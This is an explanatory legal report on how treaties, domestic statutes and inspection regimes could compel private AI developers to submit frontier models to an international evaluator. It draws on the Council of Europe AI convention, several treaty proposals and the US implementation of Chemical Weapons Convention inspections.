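# Legal authority to compel private AI developers to submit models to an international evaluator

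## How a treaty duty reaches a private company

An international AI evaluator would be a body that several states set up or recognise to test AI models on their behalf. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a rule it might check. Under this rule, every new frontier model would have to be tested for how far it widens access to weapons of mass destruction, and its developer would have to deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing it at scale.

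No evaluator with compulsory powers exists. The obstacles are partly political and partly legal. Treaties bind states, but most frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time, belong to companies. The company that trains a model, its developer, holds the model weights. These are the numbers learned in training, and anyone with them and enough computing power can run the model. A developer has signed no treaty and owes an international body nothing under one. An evaluator can compel it only through the law of some state, most obviously its home state, where it is registered or headquartered.

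### The state's duty and the company's duty

If a treaty obliges each party to ensure that its developers open their frontier models to the evaluator, one developer's refusal does not by itself put its home state in breach. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies international law, set out the default rule in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state is responsible for its own organs and for people acting under their direction or control, but not for a private company merely because the company has its nationality. The state can, however, be responsible for its own failure to act. For example, the Commission says that if private individuals seize an embassy, the host state is not responsible for the seizure as such, but it is responsible if it did not take the necessary steps to protect the building or regain control of it.

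Deep-sea mining provides the closest example of a treaty regime that works through private companies. *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, addresses companies that mine the seabed beyond national waters under a state's sponsorship. The law of the sea convention gives the sponsoring state a "responsibility to ensure" that its contractor obeys the rules. The judges read this as a duty of conduct, or due diligence, which requires the state to use adequate means and do its utmost but not to guarantee that the contractor always complies. Under the convention, the state is not liable for damage caused by a contractor's violations if it has adopted laws, regulations and administrative measures "reasonably appropriate" for securing compliance. An unenforced statute would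 not be enough, because due diligence includes vigilance in enforcement. The standard is also stricter for riskier activities and changes with scientific knowledge, which matters for AI because the risks change from one model to the next.

In its July 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice reasoned the same way about greenhouse gases. If a state has a duty to regulate private emitters and fails to do so, the wrongful act is the state's own omission, so the emitters' conduct need not be attributed to it. The Court added that a state that breaches the duty must still perform it. By analogy, a state that let one model go untested would still have to give the evaluator access to that model.

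Both opinions are advisory and interpret other treaties, so an AI treaty's own wording would take precedence. Its drafters could make the state's duty stricter. The International Law Commission allows for a specific undertaking or guarantee, under which a state accepts responsibility for private conduct for which it would not otherwise be responsible. According to Baker and colleagues, the treaty can also define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, or the parties can presume that a refusal hides a substantive violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

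A government cannot excuse a breach of a treaty by saying that its parliament declined to pass the necessary law. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, whether a state's conduct is wrongful depends only on international law, even if domestic law permits the conduct. The other parties may then take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts meant to bring the state back into compliance, but the company itself has no duty under these rules.

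### The chain from treaty to sanction

To bind the developer, a state normally has to complete six steps.

1. The treaty text states what each party must secure: which models, what kind of access, at what moment, and with what protection for secrets.
2. Ratification makes the text binding on the state in international law.
3. Implementing legislation, a domestic law, turns the state's duty into duties of persons and companies. It has to define a frontier model precisely enough for a court to apply.
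4. The legislation names a national authority, such as a ministry or regulator, that receives the evaluator's requests and has power to act on them.
5. The authority issues an order to a particular company about a particular model, with a deadline. The company can usually contest the order in court.
6. If the company still refuses, the authority or a court imposes a sanction: a fine, a ban on release, in some systems a criminal penalty.

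The evaluator asks the state for access to a model, and the state, not the evaluator, orders the developer to provide it. Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention reach private plants in the same way. A gap at any step can stop the process. If a state has a statute but has not designated an authority to enforce it, nobody can issue the order. If the penalty is a small fixed fine, a developer with large revenues may pay it and withhold the model.

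The third step involves restating the treaty and adding to it. A witness told the UK Parliament that when courts could not apply a treaty obligation directly, drafters restate it in language fit for an Act. The witness's example was the Hague convention on taking evidence abroad, which required an Act to give courts the power to make requests and further provisions to set out the procedure. Legislation for an AI treaty would need to add at least as much.

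### States that need a statute and states that may not

Some treaties, called self-executing treaties, do not need the third step because courts apply them directly, without implementing legislation. States differ over when, if ever, a treaty is self-executing.

In the United Kingdom, a treaty duty almost never reaches a private company without a statute. Ministers make treaties under the royal prerogative, the residue of the Crown's old powers, but they cannot change the law without Parliament. As the UK Supreme Court explained in the *Miller* case of 2017, a treaty therefore binds the country internationally but creates no rights or obligations in domestic law until a statute gives it effect. That statute can also cover rules made after it is passed. Under the European Communities Act 1972, new European rules became part of British law, in some cases with no further domestic legislation,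 for as long as Parliament kept the Act in force. Parliament could in principle do the same for an evaluator's testing rules, which would otherwise need a new law whenever the tests changed.

The United States allows self-executing treaties, but its courts look for clear signs that a treaty is self-executing. The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellin v. Texas* (2008). José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican national, was on death row in Texas. The police had not told him of his right under the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations to have his consulate informed of his arrest. In 2004 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had violated the convention in the cases of 51 named Mexicans, including Medellín, and owed them a review of their convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush then issued a memorandum telling state courts to give effect to that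 judgment. The Texas court refused, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal.

The Supreme Court held that the judgment was not domestic law, though nobody disputed that it bound the United States internationally. A treaty becomes domestic law only if Congress passes a statute to implement it, or if the treaty conveys an intention to be self-executing and the country ratifies it on those terms. The United Nations Charter provides that each member "undertakes to comply" with the International Court's decisions, and the justices read those words as a promise of future action by the political branches. The President could not turn that promise into domestic law alone, because that is a task for Congress.

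An AI treaty in which each party "undertakes to provide access" would very likely bind the United States but impose no duty on a developer in California. The President could still use powers under existing statutes, but could not order the company to comply based on the treaty alone. Treaty drafters could impose the duty directly on developers, and the Senate could consent on that understanding, but the text would still have to provide for a competent authority, a procedure and a penalty. Even then, Congress could override the duty in American courts by passing a later, inconsistent statute.

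In *Executing Foster v. Neilson*, Sloss (2012) argues that the doctrine conflates two different questions and leads judges to look for a "fictitious intent" of the treaty makers about domestic effect. Sloss would have courts look instead at the constitutional and statutory rules that determine who has domestic authority to carry out a treaty. For a negotiator, the holding matters more than this dispute, so it is safest to assume that Congress must act.

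In the Netherlands, a treaty can bind private companies directly. Under article 93 of the constitution, treaty provisions "whose scope may encompass everyone" become binding once published, as do decisions of international bodies with the same scope (translation from ITCILO's *Constitution of the Netherlands*). Article 94 gives them precedence over conflicting domestic law. Article 92, which appears in the NUS Centre for International Law's *Compilation of provisions on treaty practice* (2012), goes further by allowing a treaty to confer legislative, executive and judicial powers on an international institution. On paper, the Dutch state could therefore let an evaluator give orders directly to a Dutch developer. Much would still depend on the treaty's wording. A clause requiring each *state* to ensure access is addressed to governments, so a Dutch court could well find that it does not bind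 developers.

### Which state can reach the developer

A state needs a link to a company before it can regulate it, and three links matter here. Territory covers people, buildings and machines inside the state's borders. Nationality covers companies incorporated or based there, wherever they operate. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea relied on nationality, together with control, when it described how sponsoring states reach their contractors. Market access covers any company that wants to sell to the state's residents, because the state attaches conditions to the sale. International lawyers disagree about how far such conditions may govern what a company does outside the state.

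A state may make laws about some conduct abroad, but its officials may not enter premises in another country to enforce them without that country's consent.

A developer may have its headquarters in one state, its servers in a second and its users in a third. The home state has the most power over the company because its orders bind the company as a legal person. It can demand documents, staff and weights, even weights stored on a foreign server, and it can punish the company and its directors on its own territory. The server state can send inspectors into the data centre and order machines switched off, but the building may belong to a cloud provider that cannot decrypt what it stores, and the engineers and safety records are in the home state. The users' state can require a test before release and fine the company or bar it from the market if it refuses. It cannot send inspectors into the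 other two states, and it has little power over a model that the developer uses only internally.

A treaty that referred loosely to developers "under the jurisdiction" of each party might give all three states a duty over the same model, or let each wait for the others to act. The home state can also forbid what the users' state requires. Under American law, for example, showing controlled technology to a foreign tester can count as an export (a "deemed export"), even inside the United States. If the home state stays outside the treaty, the other two keep only the powers just described, and the developer can avoid a condition on market access by leaving the market.

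### Consent, pressure and compulsion

Most outside testing of frontier models has not relied on any such mechanism. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that developers typically give assessors non-public access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. It also reports that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessments.

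A developer is compelled to submit its model if a law penalizes refusal, whereas under consent it can refuse without any official penalty. Governments can also apply pressure that falls between the two, such as making a procurement contract depend on testing or signaling that legislation will follow if companies hold back. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audits into procurement and that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. Neither measure would compel a company that was willing to forgo the contract or accept the bad report, but both would give companies a reason not to refuse.

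A company that consents to evaluation can set limits in the contract and, subject to its terms, withdraw. A company that is compelled loses that freedom, but it can challenge the order in court and usually has statutory protection for what it hands over. Informal pressure can leave a company without either the freedom or the legal safeguards, which is one reason a developer might prefer a clear statute to a request it is afraid to refuse. The evaluator also has reason to prefer a statute, because a company that cooperates voluntarily may end access when a test goes badly.

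The home state's consent is separate from the company's. A developer has not agreed to a test just because its home state ratified the treaty, and a developer that does agree must still follow that state's export rules.

### What "access" can mean

A duty to give access leaves much undecided until someone specifies what the evaluator can access. The levels of access below are ordered roughly from least to most intrusive, and each affects a different legal interest.

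| Level | What the evaluator gets | Legal interest chiefly at stake |
|---|---|---|
| API access | Use of the model through an interface, while the weights stay on the developer's servers | Freedom of contract, including terms of use that may prohibit hostile testing |
| API with safeguards off | The same, on a version that does not refuse dangerous requests | Public security and export control, because the answers may themselves be sensitive |
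| Internal documents | Risk assessments, incident reports, decision logs, training records | Trade secrets, and the privacy of staff and users |
| Weights | The model itself, to inspect or modify | Trade secrets at their most valuable; export control and national security |
| Presence on site | Entry to offices and data centres, interviews with staff | Property and protection against searches; the rights of employees |

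A trade secret here is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes steps to keep secret. Model weights fit this definition very well, since a rival with a copy would need only computing power to run the product.

Auditors can find less when they have less access to a model. According to Brundage and colleagues, a few weeks of work through an API might support a statement that the auditors found no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks. Such an audit could not detect deliberate concealment or a model the company had never disclosed. To learn the worst a model can do, auditors need the version without safeguards. Brundage and colleagues think agreements between rivals such as the United States and China may require inspections of weights and training data, as well as short-notice visits to facilities. They judged this level of scrutiny infeasible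 in January 2026.

Technical measures could ease part of the legal conflict. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a chip that run only code both sides have approved. The evaluator could test the weights there without ever holding a copy, and could check that the model under test is the one the developer deploys. A law could then require developers to allow testing without requiring them to hand over the weights. The technique is still immature. Brundage and colleagues cite a trial involving Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models with developers' consent, but it covered only small systems that were not in production. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. They note that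 inspectors with physical access can often make up for missing technology, but this creates another difficulty for those drafting implementing legislation, because inspectors would need to enter private premises.

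## What AI treaties and draft treaties ask of developers

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the first binding treaty on AI, leaves each state to decide what it will require of private companies. It opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024 and is meant to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organization separate from the European Union. The United States, Canada and Japan also took part in the negotiations.

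### The Council of Europe convention

Article 3 requires each party to apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, including a developer that sells its model to the public, the party need only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's object and purpose. It must declare whether it will do this by applying the convention's main chapters to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it may amend its declaration at any time.

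The Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists three such declarations. Norway will apply the main chapters to companies. Ukraine will take other appropriate measures, which it does not name. The European Union will apply the chapters through its own AI Act, so the Act determines what a developer selling in the EU must do. The United Kingdom and the United States signed on the first day without a declaration, and each can still make one when it ratifies.

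Before the convention opened for signature, the Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly criticized this flexibility, regretting that the text "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", as CAIDP reported in *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty, but Concerns Remain*. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) notes that the convention does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI.

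Article 3 also lets a party exempt activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law. It excludes national defence entirely. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The research exemption would matter a great deal to an international evaluator, which would want to find dangers before release. Article 16 requires parties to mandate testing before first use "where appropriate". A state can therefore make release conditional on a test, but the convention generally does not oblige it to supervise a model during development.

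No clause gives an outside body the right to examine a model. Article 16 does not specify who must carry out the tests, so a state could accept tests run by the developer. Article 14 requires states to ensure that information about systems that could significantly affect human rights goes to "bodies authorised to access that information", but domestic law decides which bodies those are. Article 26 comes closest to compulsion because it requires each party to have an independent oversight mechanism with the powers it needs. A state could give that mechanism the power to inspect models, and a developer that refused would face whatever penalty domestic law imposed.

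Enforcement between states is weak. Parties report periodically to a conference, which can make recommendations. They settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

The convention also has only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026, and has not entered into force, according to the Dutch register. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least four more signatories would have to ratify, including at least three member states, followed by a waiting period of just over three months. According to the Council of Europe (2026), Albania's signature on 15 June 2026 brought the number of signatories to 21, which do not include China.

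### Four proposals that go further

Researchers have proposed agreements that would impose stricter duties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a "conditional AI safety treaty" that would allow the development of powerful models to continue only while audits found the risk acceptable. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a treaty, drafted for the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that would halt progress toward AI far more capable than humans. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes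 that an international body certify states whose AI regulation meets its standards.

All four rely on states to regulate companies. They differ in what a state must require and in what happens after a refusal.

| Proposal | Domestic law needed | Access | If a company refuses | If a state refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional AI safety treaty | Compulsory audits of large models and a power to pause development | Access to a model's inner workings for national safety institutes or other public bodies | Not spelled out; development pauses if an institute finds unacceptable risk | No fixed penalty; trade and shared benefits as incentives to join |
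| "IAEA for AI" | Notice of large training runs, security rules, independent tests, possibly approval before release | Controlled access to the model, "perhaps" including the weights | No large stock of advanced chips | No imports of advanced chips |
| Superintelligence agreement | Bans on large training runs and some research | Physical access to AI chips | Unauthorized training above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence | Denial of chips, sanctions and, if needed, disruption of the project |
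| Jurisdictional certification | Licences for large training runs and bans on certain imports | The international body examines states, not firms | No licence, and possibly no cloud computing | Other states ban its AI-dependent goods |

### What the evaluator could see

Scholefield and colleagues describe evaluators' access in the most detail. Public evaluators would have "grey or white box" access, which at its fullest includes the weights, the model's internal calculations and the ability to retrain it. They would test each model during development, at intervals approved by the national AI safety institutes. The duty would apply to models trained with more computation than a threshold set by the institutes, and would ideally cover military as well as civilian models.

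This may still not amount to international testing. Scholefield and colleagues cite research suggesting that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own jurisdiction, so institutes would have to accept one another's results. China, for example, would have to trust an American institute's report on American models. This would protect developers' secrets better than giving foreign testers access to the weights, but it would give other states less assurance. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body could reduce suspicion between states by carrying out on-site inspections.

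Their wording also leaves unclear who could stop a project. The abstract gives the network of institutes "authority to pause development", but in the detailed recommendations the institutes judge the risk and the states "ensure" the pause. A developer ordered to stop by a foreign or international network could ask a court which domestic law gave the network that power. The developer would have fewer grounds to challenge an order that its own government issued under a statute.

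Another gap arises when a developer refuses to give access. The institutes must be "convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. This seems to put the burden of proof on the developer, because an institute that has not examined the model has no reason to be convinced. However, the pause follows only if an institute determines that the risk *is* unacceptable, which it may struggle to show without access. A treaty could close this gap by making refusal a ground for a pause.

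Belfield would build up access in stages. Companies would first notify the government of frontier training runs, report on their security and large data centres, and share their own safety results. Independent testers would later get controlled use of the model ("structured access") and possibly its weights. Regulators could eventually withhold permission to release a model that failed. An International AI Agency would harmonize and monitor these domestic systems, and try out audits and inspections of data centres only in its last phase.

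The superintelligence agreement gives inspectors access to chips because its main purpose is to prevent training, not to test finished models. It would ban training with more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Training with between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

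These limits are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. A developer could not legally train a new frontier model on that scale, so it would have none to submit for testing. Developers of smaller models would probably have to reveal their training methods to show that they used only approved techniques. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information, but they think a race to superintelligence would be more dangerous.

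### How strictly the state must control companies

Article I of the superintelligence draft provides that each party "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence within its jurisdiction. This sounds stricter than the "responsibility to ensure" in the law of the sea, which requires states only to do their utmost, but a court could still read "prevents" as a duty of effort. Scher and colleagues want more than that, arguing that nobody can be allowed to build a superintelligence even once. If the parties intend a state to answer for every violation by a company, the text should include an express guarantee.

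Article II goes further than most arms control rules by creating a presumption. If a project exceeds the limits without authorization from the treaty's technical body, the parties must assume that it aims to build superintelligence, so an inspector would not need to prove the developer's intent. But the presumption applies between the parties, and a criminal court in the developer's home state might not accept it as proof of the company's guilt.

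The draft is weaker where an inspection needs approval. Its Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, approves challenge inspections by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own data centres. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues partly compensate by letting the two governments gather their own intelligence, including from satellites, but such intelligence would seldom reveal what a model can do.

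### Denying chips to companies and states that refuse

Under Belfield's sanction, a company that rejected oversight could not accumulate the chips it needed to train a frontier model, and a state without a certified regulatory system could not import them. This requires no fine or prosecution, but it depends on a concentrated industry. According to Belfield, many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each of the nuclear-related goods under international export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

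The threat would have less effect on a developer that already had enough chips, unless the law also allowed the government to shut those chips down. Belfield proposes halting training runs that break the rules and possibly sanctioning the companies responsible. Import controls would also put little pressure on the United States, whose cooperation the other parties need to control the chip supply. Belfield acknowledges that the case for all these institutions would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, reduced the need for large concentrations of chips.

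### Certifying states through trade

Trager and colleagues would instead use access to export markets as leverage. Their proposed International AI Organization would set standards and check whether each state had put them into law. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes similar work by the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, and by the international aviation and shipping agencies. These bodies monitor states' regulations and in some cases check that states enforce them.

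As Scholefield and colleagues summarize the system, a firm would need a licence to train a model using more than a certain amount of computation, and cloud companies could refuse to serve firms without one. Certified states would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Trager and colleagues would extend the import ban to goods whose supply chains contain AI from an uncertified state, so it could affect a car whose manufacturer used such AI to design it.

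If a developer refused a test that its licence required, its own government would be expected to withdraw the licence. If the government did nothing, the organization could withdraw the state's certification. Other exporters in that state would then lose sales, which would give them a strong reason to lobby for enforcement. A foreign evaluator would still have no right to test the model unless the organization made such access one of its standards.

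There is some evidence that trade is a useful lever. A 2022 study by Hoffman and others, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, found that treaties worked better when they dealt with trade or finance and provided for enforcement. Scholefield and colleagues think certification could give other states a powerful incentive to join if leading AI states such as the United States and China took part.

The incentive would work poorly if the United States and China stayed out. The certified states would have to give up American and Chinese AI, along with many goods made with it, and some would probably prefer to abandon the ban. Even a determined government would struggle to enforce the ban, because customs officers cannot tell from a finished product which model helped design it and would have to rely on manufacturers' records.

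The import ban could also conflict with trade law. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally prevent members from banning imports because of their origin, so a state would have to rely on an exception, such as the one for national security. There is a partial precedent in a United States ban on shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 1998 that the United States had applied the ban in a discriminatory way, but in 2001 it accepted a revised version that gave exporting countries more choice over how they protected turtles. An AI certification scheme would probably need similar flexibility.

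A state could also meet every standard and still fail to detect a dangerous model. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK AI Security Institute's warning that evaluations cannot yet act as a "certification" of safety. They also report that some researchers think rivalry between the major powers makes any such treaty infeasible for now, and favour voluntary codes and technical standards. Those might come sooner, but a developer could ignore them unless a government wrote them into law.

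### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to broker a global agreement on AI (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November he set out plans for a "Manchester Compact", named after the summit's host city. It would call for human intervention, incident reporting and "independent safety checks" (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026).

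That phrase is the main public indication of how verification might work. It is unclear whether the checks would be compulsory tests by an international body or the voluntary tests that some developers already allow. It is also unclear whether testers would have access to weights or unreleased models, and what would happen if a developer refused.

G20 leaders usually issue political declarations, which do not bind states as a treaty does. Even a binding compact would impose no duty on a British developer until Parliament passed a statute. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, though some members of Parliament are pressing for stronger domestic oversight. If the government waits for an agreement before legislating, the compact could exist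 for some time before anyone in Britain had the power to enforce its safety checks against a company.

The diplomacy is also difficult. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* ("'Coalition of the Willing' for AI", 2026), a Greek report based on Politico's coverage, describes American reservations, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. Krasodomski's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. A smaller coalition could require a safety check before a model went on sale in its own markets, but it could not force an American or Chinese developer to give evaluators access to a model it kept at home.

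## Chemical plants in the United States: international inspectors on private property

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which more than 190 states have joined, is the closest precedent for an international evaluator with a right of access to private companies. It bans chemical weapons and lets international inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enter commercial plants to check that nobody is making these weapons there.

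The United States ratified the convention in April 1997, days before it took effect. Because the treaty was not self-executing, Congress had to pass the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, which it did in October 1998. In June 1999 President Bill Clinton made the State Department the national authority that deals with the OPCW and authorized the Commerce Department to obtain warrants. Detailed regulations followed later that year. The first inspection of an American industrial site took place in May 2000, three years after the convention took effect. By then the OPCW had carried out more than 300 industrial inspections in other countries, some at foreign subsidiaries of American companies. Developers would release several generations of frontier models during a similar delay under an AI treaty.

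### From declaration to inspection

A company must first declare its chemicals. The convention sorts the most worrying ones into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with a history as weapons, Schedule 2 covers immediate precursors with limited commercial use, and Schedule 3 covers older weapons and precursors that industry makes in bulk. Companies also declare large-scale production of other organic chemicals, because a plant that makes them may be able to make weapons too.

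The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the inspections. Its rules for ordinary visits, *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, set the following limits.

| Type of chemical | Annual quantity above which inspectors may visit | Notice of a routine inspection | Time limit | Maximum visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 grams | 24 hours before the team reaches the country | Set for each site | Set for each site according to risk |
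| Schedule 2 | 10 kilograms to 10 metric tons, depending on the chemical | 48 hours before arrival at the site | 96 hours | 2 per site |
| Schedule 3 | 200 metric tons | 120 hours before arrival at the site | 24 hours | 2 per site |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 metric tons | 120 hours before arrival at the site | 24 hours | 2 per site |

The last two groups together may receive no more than 20 inspections a year nationwide. The quantities let a company tell in advance whether the rules cover it, as the computing thresholds in the AI proposals do.

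The U.S. government and the OPCW then settle the details for a particular site in a facility agreement. The company does not sign it, but can help prepare for the negotiations and usually observe them. Title 22 of the U.S. Code, which contains the 1998 Act's inspection rules, requires the agreement to list the areas, equipment, computers, records, data and samples that inspectors may and may not examine. The agreement cannot take away the owner's right to refuse consent to an inspection.

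When the OPCW announces a routine inspection, the State Department normally has six hours to send the owner a written notice. The notice gives the type of inspection, the reason for choosing the site, the dates and the inspectors' names. BIS separately asks whether the company consents. If the company has not agreed within four hours, BIS seeks a warrant.

The U.S. Code requires an FBI agent to accompany each inspection team, except at plants that destroy the government's own chemical weapons. Employees of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not go along, which presumably reassures owners that a treaty inspection will not lead to a pollution case. The President can object to individual inspectors, and no court can review the objection. A host team led by BIS escorts the inspectors throughout, and its leader decides whether a request to see a particular room or record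 is reasonable.

BIS's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* describes a typical visit. The company gives a briefing of up to three hours. The inspectors then tour the site, follow the process lines, and compare production logs and inventories with the company's declaration. The company can shield secrets unrelated to the inspection under agreed limits, an arrangement known as managed access. Staff may cover equipment, log off computers, black out parts of documents or plan a route that avoids sensitive areas. They must tell the host team what is confidential, because the team will not protect information they have not identified. The inspectors discuss their preliminary findings with the host team and the company, and the OPCW issues a final report, with no pass or fail grade, about two weeks after the inspectors return.

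Unless the convention requires it, inspectors may not examine financial, pricing, personnel or research data. The exclusion of research data would not suit an AI evaluator, because training records, internal test results and unreleased versions of a model are all research data. Without access to them, an evaluator would learn little more than a paying customer could.

### What the government must show a judge

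An owner may withhold consent "for any reason or no reason". For a routine inspection, the government must then obtain an administrative warrant, a court order allowing a regulatory inspection on a lower showing than a criminal search needs. It applies to a federal judge or magistrate judge, normally without the company present. Under the U.S. Code, its affidavit must show that:

- the convention is in force for the United States;
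- the plant has to report data under the Act and is subject to routine inspection;
- the inspection has a purpose that the Act allows for that kind of plant, such as checking a declaration;
- the OPCW chose the site by the convention's procedures, which for Schedule 3 plants means random selection, weighted by geography and by the information available about each site;
- the visit falls within the annual limits in the Act;
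- the inspection will start and finish within stated times and, unless the plant agrees otherwise, will not exceed the convention's time limit.

The affidavit must also identify the areas, items and documents the government wants to search or seize. If it meets these requirements, the judge must issue the warrant promptly, even if nobody suspects the company of wrongdoing.

By contrast, any party to the convention that suspects a violation can demand a challenge inspection at a site in another party's territory, even if the company has declared nothing there. According to BIS's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*, the OPCW must notify the United States at least 12 hours before the team reaches the country, the company has four hours to respond, and the inspection can last up to 84 hours. If the company refuses, the Justice Department needs a criminal search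 warrant. To get one, it must show probable cause to believe that someone has violated or is violating the Act, support this under oath, and describe exactly what it wants to search. It must also give the judge the evidence or reasons supplied by the accusing state.

### Penalties for refusing entry

The Act forbids anyone to wilfully refuse, delay or impede an inspection that it authorizes. This can be reconciled with the owner's right to withhold consent if an inspection counts as authorized only after the owner has consented or a judge has issued a warrant. On that reading, an owner who turns down BIS's request commits no offence unless they then block inspectors who have a warrant.

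The U.S. Code allows a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each day of refusal. Congress set that figure in 1998, and agencies now adjust such penalties for inflation. The company can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who must consider its ability to pay. It can then appeal to a federal court. Anyone who knowingly breaks the rule also risks a criminal fine and up to a year in prison. Failing to keep or submit required records is a separate offence, with a civil penalty of up to $5,000.

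At the 1998 rate, a full year of refusal would cost about $9 million, which a frontier developer could easily afford. The possibility of prison would probably worry its executives more. Federal courts can also order a company to do what the Act or the convention requires, and a company that disobeyed would be in contempt of court.

### The inspection record

By February 2006 the United States had submitted about 7,400 declarations and amendments to the OPCW, and BIS had hosted 67 inspections. BIS (2008) reported a rate of about one inspection a month, and by January 2009 BIS had hosted its hundredth. The program is still running. BIS's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* gives some plants until 14 December 2026 to report that their output has fallen below the inspection threshold.

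These totals do not show how many owners refused consent, and it is unclear whether the government has ever sought a warrant. The Act requires an annual report to Congress on the number and cost of inspections, suspected industrial espionage and claims of lost trade secrets, but it does not specifically require a count of warrants.

Owners have good reasons to consent. A judge must issue the warrant if given a proper affidavit, so refusing a routine inspection gains little time. The chemical industry also supported the convention. AI developers might be less willing to cooperate, particularly if a bad result could delay a product, so an AI statute's rules on refusal would probably be challenged in court sooner.

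### The constitutional case for routine inspections

The Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and requires probable cause for a warrant. The Justice Department's *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996), a statement to a Senate subcommittee, argued that the planned inspections would satisfy it. The government needs no warrant if the owner consents. If the owner refuses, a judge can approve a regulatory inspection without evidence of wrongdoing, provided that reasonable standards govern the choice of site, because the amendment protects business premises less strongly than homes. The OPCW would choose from declared plants by neutral criteria, and the owners would know in advance that inspectors might come. The department added that chemical manufacturing is already so heavily regulated that plant owners can expect less privacy than most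 businesses.

For the standard of proof, the department relied on *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). A federal law allowed safety inspectors to enter almost any workplace without a warrant, and the owner of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho turned one away. The Supreme Court held that the inspector needed a warrant, but that the government could obtain one by showing that it had chosen the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria. The 1998 Act follows this approach closely. Its affidavit is essentially proof that the OPCW followed such a plan.

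The point about heavy regulation came from *New York v. Burger* (1987), in which police searched a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant, looking for stolen car parts. The Supreme Court upheld the search because junkyards were a "closely regulated" industry. The Court set three conditions for such searches: the government must have a substantial interest, inspections without warrants must be necessary, and the rules must limit inspectors' discretion as a warrant would.

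This is the weakest part of the department's case. Rotunda's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1998), published before Congress passed the Act, pointed out that the Supreme Court treats closely regulated industries as rare exceptions. The Court had also recognized that Dow Chemical, an obvious target for inspection, could reasonably expect privacy inside its buildings. *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) strengthened this objection. The Court struck down a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand. It noted that it had recognized only four closely regulated industries (liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards) and declined to add hotels. A business outside that group must be able to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before it faces a penalty for refusing.

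This criticism does not apply to the 1998 Act because the Act does not rely on the exception for closely regulated industries. If the owner refuses, the inspectors need a warrant, so a judge reviews the inspection before anyone faces a penalty. An AI statute should also require a warrant when a developer refuses. AI developers lack the long history of close supervision found in mining or liquor sales, and a court would probably not treat them as closely regulated merely because Congress had just begun to regulate them.

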